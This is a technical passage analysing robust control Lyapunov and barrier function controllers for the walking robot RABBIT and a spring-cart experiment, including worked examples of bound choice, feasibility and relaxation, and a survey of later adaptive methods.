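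Sreenath later helped replace the bounds with learned values. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020) split the true V̇ into the nominal value and two error terms, much as above, but trained a neural network to predict the terms because adaptive and robust controllers may often get the size of the uncertainty wrong. Finding a good bound is still difficult. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that classical robust designs require a known bound, and that estimates of it from data are either heuristic or too low.

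### RABBIT with an unknown load

In the journal paper's simulations, Nguyen and Sreenath computed a gait for RABBIT without a load, and the robot then had to follow that gait with an unknown load on its torso.

The largest load, 15 kg, is 47% of the robot's mass, but this is hard to compare with the 200% in the 2015 paper. Tripling every link's mass and inertia doesn't change how the robot moves with its motors off, because gravity and inertia grow together. The landings and the zero dynamics also stay the same, so the planned gait is still a natural gait for the heavier robot, and the motors only have to supply three times the torque. A load on the torso alone moves the centre of mass and changes the zero dynamics, so even perfect tracking of the outputs produces a somewhat different walk. The 2015 paper's abstract doesn't make clear whether its test scaled all links equally. If it did,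 the 15 kg load may be the harder test in this respect.

In the first set of simulations, the robot starts slightly off its gait, with V = 5.8. The simulations compare three controllers over three steps, all with torque limits: the plain CLF-QP, the CLF-QP with contact constraints, and the robust CLF-QP with robust contact constraints.

With no load, the plain CLF-QP fails even though its model is correct. It has no contact constraints, so the ratio of horizontal to vertical force peaks at about 2.4, three times the limit of 0.8, and the foot slips. Adding those constraints prevents this as long as the model is correct. With a 5 kg load, the ratio under the CLF-QP with contact constraints rises to about 1.1, again above the limit, while under the robust controller it peaks at about 0.3. With 15 kg, both non-robust controllers become unstable and fail in the first step, while the robust controller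 keeps walking with a peak ratio of about 0.4.

The peaks of 0.3 and 0.4 are so far below 0.8 that the robust contact constraints may have had little effect. The planned gait respects the friction limit by design, so a controller that follows it closely will usually respect the limit too. The robust controller tracked the gait better than the others, but it differs from the second controller in both its condition on V and its contact constraints, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

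Nguyen and Sreenath also report that the robust controller's inputs stayed in nearly the same range as those of the other two. The robust input was 15 times larger in the example above because that example compares two controllers at a single instant, in the same state. Over a whole step, a controller that does too little at first lets the error grow and then needs large torques to correct it.

In the second set the robot also had to place its feet on given footholds, a requirement that two barrier functions enforce. Nguyen and Sreenath drew 100 random combinations, each with a load between 5 and 15 kg and ten step lengths between 0.35 and 0.55 m. The planned gait has a step length of 0.45 m, so the robot had to lengthen or shorten its steps by up to 10 cm. They ran each combination with four controllers: the nominal and the robust CBF-CLF-QP (the CLF-QP with barrier conditions added), each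 with and without friction constraints.

The robust approach succeeded in 97% of the runs and the nominal one in 2%. In discussing the result, Nguyen and Sreenath do not specify whether these percentages are for the versions with friction constraints or without them. The gap is so wide that this hardly affects the main conclusion that, with loads in this range, the robust controller is far more reliable than one that depends on the nominal model for precise foot placement.

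The worst-case conditions are supposed to hold for every error within the bounds, yet three of the hundred runs failed. In those runs an error may have exceeded its bound, the program may have had no solution, or the allowance δ may have let tracking deteriorate too far. In one run with the full 15 kg, which Nguyen and Sreenath show in detail, the robot met the foothold, vertical-force and friction constraints throughout all ten steps. They limited the runs to ten steps to save computing time, and say that longer simulations also succeeded.

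### The spring-cart experiment

The journal paper's only hardware test uses a much simpler machine, a motor-driven cart on a straight track. The test deliberately places the controller's target at 2 cm, past the 1 cm limit set by the safety constraint. The condition on V pulls the cart towards the target, and the barrier condition must stop it at or before the limit. An encoder measures the cart's position, and the computer solves the quadratic program 100 times a second.

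Nguyen and Sreenath compared the nominal and the robust CBF-CLF-QP in six cases. Both controllers always used the model of the single, undisturbed cart.

| Case | Change to the machine | Nominal controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Stayed within 1 cm | Stayed within 1 cm |
| 2 | Unknown mass added | Crossed the limit | Stayed within 1 cm |
| 3 | Unknown mass, table shaken | Crossed the limit | Stayed within 1 cm |
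| 4 | Unknown mass, second cart attached by a spring | Crossed the limit | Stayed within 1 cm |
| 5 | As in case 4, table shaken | Crossed the limit | Stayed within 1 cm |
| 6 | As in case 4, second cart shaken | Crossed the limit | Stayed within 1 cm |

The added mass alone probably explains the failure in case 2, since a braking force calculated for the light cart is too weak for the heavier one. The other cases involve more than wrong parameters. The second cart has its own motion, which the nominal model omits, and shaking the table is an outside disturbance. The robust controller does not need to distinguish these causes, because each adds some unexpected acceleration and the barrier condition allows for the total if it stays within the bounds.

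The cart can never safely reach its target, so the experiment tests the robust barrier condition but provides little evidence about tracking. Nguyen and Sreenath connect the experiment to walking through input-output linearization, which makes RABBIT's outputs behave as a linear system. As with the cart, the safety constraints limit positions while the motors control accelerations. This connection leaves out landings, contact forces and zero dynamics, which the cart doesn't have. They call the experiment preliminary and name tests on two-legged robots as future work.

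## What the Guarantees Assume

The robust controller guarantees that V falls at the required rate between landings if d₁ and d₂ stay within D₁ and D₂ and the quadratic program finds an input at every instant without using the allowance δ. Nguyen and Sreenath discuss some of the difficulties with these conditions. Others follow from their definitions, and the small numerical examples below, which are not theirs, illustrate them.

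### Choosing the bounds

Nguyen and Sreenath say that they have no principled way to choose the bounds D₁ and D₂, and leave a more formal method to future work. They suggest basing the bounds on the model errors that the designer expects, and note that the controller can change them while it runs. If the bounds are too small, a mild error can exceed them, and the robot may track poorly or violate a safety constraint. If they are too large, the program may have no solution. Nguyen and Sreenath call this a trade-off between robustness and feasibility.

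D₂ must be below 1 in every state where the controller has to act, a limit Nguyen and Sreenath do not mention. The controller has to act when Ψ is positive, and v must then be negative. If D₂ is 1 or more, (1 − D₂)v is zero or positive, and the second robust inequality, Ψ + (1 − D₂)v ≤ 0, fails.

For the lifted mass described earlier, Δ₂ = 1/k − 1, where k is the true mass divided by the nominal mass. However heavy the load, Δ₂ stays above −1, so some D₂ below 1 covers it. But if the true mass is half the nominal mass, Δ₂ is +1 and no D₂ below 1 covers it, even though the motor is twice as effective as the model predicts. This happens because D₂ bounds Δ₂ equally in both directions, so an interval that reaches +1 also reaches −1, where the input has no effect. With separate upper and lower limits, only the lower one would have to stay above −1.

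With several outputs, d₂ = aΔ₂μ/(aμ) also depends on the input μ that the program returns. Suppose there are two outputs, a = (1, 0), and the top row of Δ₂ is (−0.2, 0.3). With Ψ = 0.05 and D₂ = 0.5, the program returns μ = (−0.1, 0), and d₂ is −0.2, well within the bound. If a contact constraint forces the second entry of μ up to 1, the program returns μ = (−0.1, 1). In the controller's model, this input contributes −0.1 to V̇. The model error adds 0.32, so the input actually contributes +0.22 and makes the tracking error grow. Δ₂ has not changed, but d₂ is now −3.2, so a designer cannot derive D₂ from the load alone.

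Choi and colleagues avoid the ratio by working with the vector aΔ₂, which does not depend on the input. A worst-case condition could use a bound on the size of that vector instead of D₂, but the condition would then contain the length of μ, so the constraint would no longer be linear.

### States in which no input is enough

The one-output example in the previous section used V = 1.5y² + yẏ + 0.5ẏ², with D₁ = 0.05 and D₂ = 0.5, and required V̇ ≤ −0.5V. There y was 0.1 and ẏ was zero. Suppose now that y is still 0.1 but the output is already returning to zero at ẏ = −0.1. The input affects V̇ through a = y + ẏ, which is zero here, so no value of μ makes any difference. The robust condition becomes

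b + 0.5V + D₁ = −0.02 + 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.035 ≤ 0,

which is false, and the program has no solution.

Yet the true V̇ is −0.02, four times the required rate of decrease. The model error also acts through a, so it cannot affect V̇ in this state either. The program fails because the fixed D₁ still allows for such an effect.

The controller is already in trouble in neighbouring states, where the smallest sufficient input is very large:

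| ẏ, with y = 0.1 | a | Smallest sufficient μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −1.15 |
| −0.09 | 0.01 | −7.2 |
| −0.099 | 0.001 | −70 |
| −0.1 | 0 | None |

When η = 0, the terms V, b and a are all zero and the condition reduces to D₁ ≤ 0. Any positive fixed bound therefore leaves the program without a solution at the state the controller is meant to reach.

This conflicts with a remark in the journal paper. Nguyen and Sreenath argue from continuity that a suitable input always exists when the tracking error and the model error are both small enough, and that the program is feasible if D₁ and D₂ lie within that region. Continuity does allow some model error at each nonzero η, but the allowable error shrinks as η does. Along the line ẏ = −y in the example, the largest D₁ for which the program is feasible is 1.5y². This limit falls from 0.015 at y = 0.1 to 0.00015 at y = 0.01, and no fixed positive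 D₁ keeps the program feasible as y approaches zero.

A bound that scales with the state removes the conflict. Since d₁ = aΔ₁, a designer who knows that |Δ₁| ≤ 0.5 can use 0.5|a| in place of the fixed 0.05. At ẏ = −0.1 the condition becomes −0.015 ≤ 0, which holds with μ = 0. At η = 0 it becomes 0 ≤ 0. If there are no torque limits or other constraints, the program then has a solution in every state of the example.

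The drawback is that the input changes abruptly. Near zero error, the smallest sufficient μ is about −1 when a is positive and about +1 when a is negative, with a very narrow transition between them. A computer that updates the input at fixed intervals would tend to overshoot and switch back and forth. Nguyen and Sreenath describe this chattering as the main disadvantage of sliding mode control, an older robust method that drives the tracking error to zero by switching.

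### Errors near the safety limit

A fixed bound E₁ also fails to cover the error in the barrier condition as h approaches 0. Since B = 1/h, Ḃ = −ḣ/h², so an error of 0.04 in ḣ becomes an error of 1 in Ḃ at h = 0.2 and of 400 at h = 0.01.

Writing the robust condition in terms of h shows the consequence. With E₂ = 0 for simplicity, the controller keeps the nominal ḣ at or above

E₁h² − γh³.

The term E₁h² is the margin against model error, and it is zero at h = 0. The error in ḣ may be nonzero there, so it can push the state past the limit.

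The margin may still protect a state that starts further inside. With E₁ = 3 and γ = 10, the expression above equals 0.04 at h = 0.2, just enough to offset the error, so a state that starts above h = 0.2 cannot fall below it. At h = 0.1 the expression gives only 0.02, so a state that starts there has no such protection. This kind of buffer may be why the robust controller kept the cart within its limit.

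A designer can avoid the problem by bounding the error in ḣ directly. Nguyen and Sreenath note that their method does not depend on a particular barrier function. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, recommend functions that are zero at the limit, like h, over ones that become infinite there, like 1/h. If a model error makes the condition on 1/h impossible to satisfy, the input has to grow without bound. With h, the state can cross the limit while the input stays finite, and the same condition then pushes the state back.

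Xu and colleagues also show how far it can cross. If the error is bounded and small enough, a slightly larger set stays invariant, meaning that a state that starts inside it remains there. Their example is a car that should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, so h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance between the cars and v the following car's speed. The controller enforces ḣ ≥ −κh without knowing the slope of the road. For κ = 5 and slopes that change the acceleration by up to a tenth of g₀, the car can come at most

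1.8 × 9.81 × 0.1 / 5 = 0.353 m

too close, and in their simulation it used almost all of this. A larger κ reduces the violation but requires harder braking. Someone who knows the bound could also add 0.353 m to the required distance, and the true distance would then stay legal.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), by Kolathaya and Ames, defined this idea generally for disturbances that act through the input, and *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) builds on it. An unknown load on RABBIT is harder to handle because it also affects the one degree of freedom that no motor drives directly, so it cannot be represented as an error in the torques alone.

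### What relaxation costs

When the condition on V has no solution, the full controller relies on the allowance δ. Nguyen and Sreenath prove two theorems about how much relaxation a robot can tolerate. Let d ≥ 0 be the relaxation at each instant, so that V̇ ≤ −(c₃/ε)V + d. Dividing by V and integrating gives

V(t) ≤ e^(−c₃t/ε + w(t)) V(0), with w(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (d/V) dτ.

Thus w adds up the relaxation over time, and the same d counts for more when V is small.

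Theorem 1 covers motion without landings. If the zero dynamics have an exponentially stable periodic orbit and w stays below some finite number for all time, the corresponding orbit of the whole system is also exponentially stable. Theorem 2 covers walking, where the error must shrink enough before the next landing. For every sufficiently small ε, there is a limit w̄ such that the gait is exponentially stable if w over one complete step is at most w̄. In the proof, w̄ depends on how much more V would shrink during a step without relaxation than it needs to. For example, if V would shrink by a factor of e¹⁰ and a factor of e⁶ is enough, w can reach 4.

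These theorems supply the conditions that Galloway and colleagues lacked when they introduced δ, but a designer cannot check those conditions from the program alone. The program determines d only after the robot reaches a state, and V depends on the path it took to get there. A simulation gives w for one run, but stability requires the limit to hold for every motion that starts near the gait. Nguyen and Sreenath report no values of w for their simulations.

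A constant relaxation d shows why the division by V matters. The inequality then allows V to settle at dε/c₃ instead of zero. At that level d/V equals c₃/ε, so w grows as fast as c₃t/ε and cancels the decay in the exponent, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. In the one-output example, the fixed D₁ forces the program to use at least δ = 0.05 at zero error. If δ stays at 0.05, the guarantee is only that V eventually falls to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 or below, which is a higher limit than V's starting value of 0.015.

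Actual tracking may be much better than this bound, but it generally cannot be perfect. At η = 0, no input changes V̇, so the program chooses μ = 0 unless another constraint requires an input. The outputs then accelerate at Δ₁ and leave zero. If the input varies continuously and is zero at η = 0, tracking errors cannot go to zero while Δ₁ stays away from zero, although Nguyen and Sreenath say they do for all model errors within the bounds. Switching the input can hold the outputs at zero, but it causes chattering.

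### From accurate tracking to stable walking

Even perfect tracking would not guarantee that a loaded robot keeps walking. Theorem 2 assumes that the zero dynamics, including the landings, have a stable periodic orbit. The designer checks this with the nominal model, and the robust condition on V does not ensure that it also holds for the loaded robot.

The zero dynamics of an underactuated robot like RABBIT can show what might go wrong. Let S be the square of the angular momentum σ at the start of a step. During the step, gravity first reduces σ² and then increases it, with a net gain of W. The landing then multiplies it by a factor, say 0.8. The next step begins with

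S_next = 0.8(S + W).

If W = 10 in suitable units, S settles at 40. Suppose the robot needs S above 30 to carry its centre of mass past the supporting leg. With S at 40, it walks indefinitely. If a load then shifts the centre of mass and reduces W to 7, with everything else unchanged, S falls from 40 towards 28. The robot completes nine steps and falls backwards in the tenth, although its outputs stay at zero throughout.

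Nguyen and Sreenath's longer simulations suggest that RABBIT kept enough momentum under the loads they tried. Their comparison of contact constraints covered only three steps, too few to show a slow loss of momentum.

Landings create a second gap because the planned gait keeps the outputs at zero through a landing only for the nominal reset map R. A torso load changes R, so a landing can give the outputs nonzero velocities even if tracking was perfect beforehand. The controller would have to remove this error in every step. At best, the loaded robot would settle into a different repeating gait, with a burst of tracking error after each landing. Theorem 2 does not prove that such a gait exists.

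The stepping-stone simulations are even further from what the theorem assumes, because the step length kept changing and the robot had no single periodic gait to return to. The evidence of stability in those runs comes from the simulations themselves.

### Replacing the fixed bounds

Several later controllers estimate the model error instead of allowing for a fixed worst case. One, by Choi and colleagues, uses a neural network to learn the error terms in V̇, the barrier conditions and the contact constraints while RABBIT walks in simulation. The method assumes that V, designed with the nominal model, is also a valid control Lyapunov function for the true robot. It also needs the nominal controller to keep the robot walking long enough to produce useful data.

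They trained the network with every mass and inertia at twice its nominal value. On flat ground, the learned controller kept walking, while the nominal CLF-QP and their implementation of the L1 controller both failed. In the test, they also limited the torques and added a lag to the motors' response, which may be especially harmful to L1 adaptation because it relies on fast cancellation. On stepping stones, the learned controller completed a 20-step run without missing a stone, while the nominal one first violated the step-length constraint after 5.6 steps on average.

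The learned correction also worked for a type of error absent from its training, a weight on the torso of an otherwise normal RABBIT. On stepping stones it succeeded with weights of 43 to 72 kg. The lower limit may exist because a correction learned for a much heavier robot is too strong for a light load. When Choi and colleagues halved the true masses and inertias, the nominal controller failed after 0.06 seconds and the training failed too. They acknowledge that the program may still have no solution, although this happened far less often than with the nominal controller. The worst-case guarantee no longer holds because the network gives no bound on its error.

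Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a quantity and its uncertainty, could supply bounds that vary with the state. Nguyen and Sreenath expect these bounds to be less conservative than fixed ones, but point out that the method needs a lot of good data and takes a lot of computation for systems with many state variables (RABBIT has ten).

In *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2020), Zhao, Mao and colleagues keep a guaranteed bound but make it much smaller. A state predictor, similar to the one in L1 adaptation, estimates the current model error once every sampling interval T. The controller then only has to allow for the remaining estimation error, which they prove is below a known bound γ(T) after the first interval. They multiply γ(T) by the gradient of V, so the allowance is zero when the tracking error is zero, which avoids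 the conflict in the one-output example.

They tested the method on a simulated car following another, with an unknown disturbance of up to 0.2g₀, or 1.96 m/s². γ(T) is 2.98 at T = 10 milliseconds, which is larger than the disturbance, and 0.298 at T = 1 millisecond. With the shorter interval, the car stayed safe and performed almost as well as one whose controller knew the true error. A controller with a fixed worst-case bound also stayed safe, but slowed down more than necessary.

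The guarantee requires limits on how quickly the error can change with time and with the state. It also requires the exact input matrix g, but an unknown load on a walking robot changes g. Sensor noise may also prevent the use of very short intervals T, because the estimate is roughly the prediction gap divided by T. With T = 1 millisecond, an error of 1 mm/s in a measured velocity shifts the estimated acceleration by about 1 m/s². Zhao and colleagues' proof does not account for measurement noise.

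Better estimates alone do not ensure that the program has a solution. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for a correct model. It replaces the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α(h), where α increases with h and is zero at h = 0, with ḣ ≥ −ωα(h), and lets the program choose ω subject to a penalty. When h is positive, a large enough ω makes the condition compatible with any input limits. At h = 0, changing ω has no effect because α(h) is zero.

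In a simulation by Zeng and colleagues, a car started 100 m behind a slower one and could brake at no more than a quarter of g₀. At an initial speed of 32 m/s, the ordinary program stopped having a solution, while the new one slowed the car safely. But when they reduced the penalty on changing ω from 10⁸ to 100, the car became unsafe after about four seconds. The program had a solution at every instant up to the limit, but the inputs it computed earlier let the car approach too fast to stop in time.
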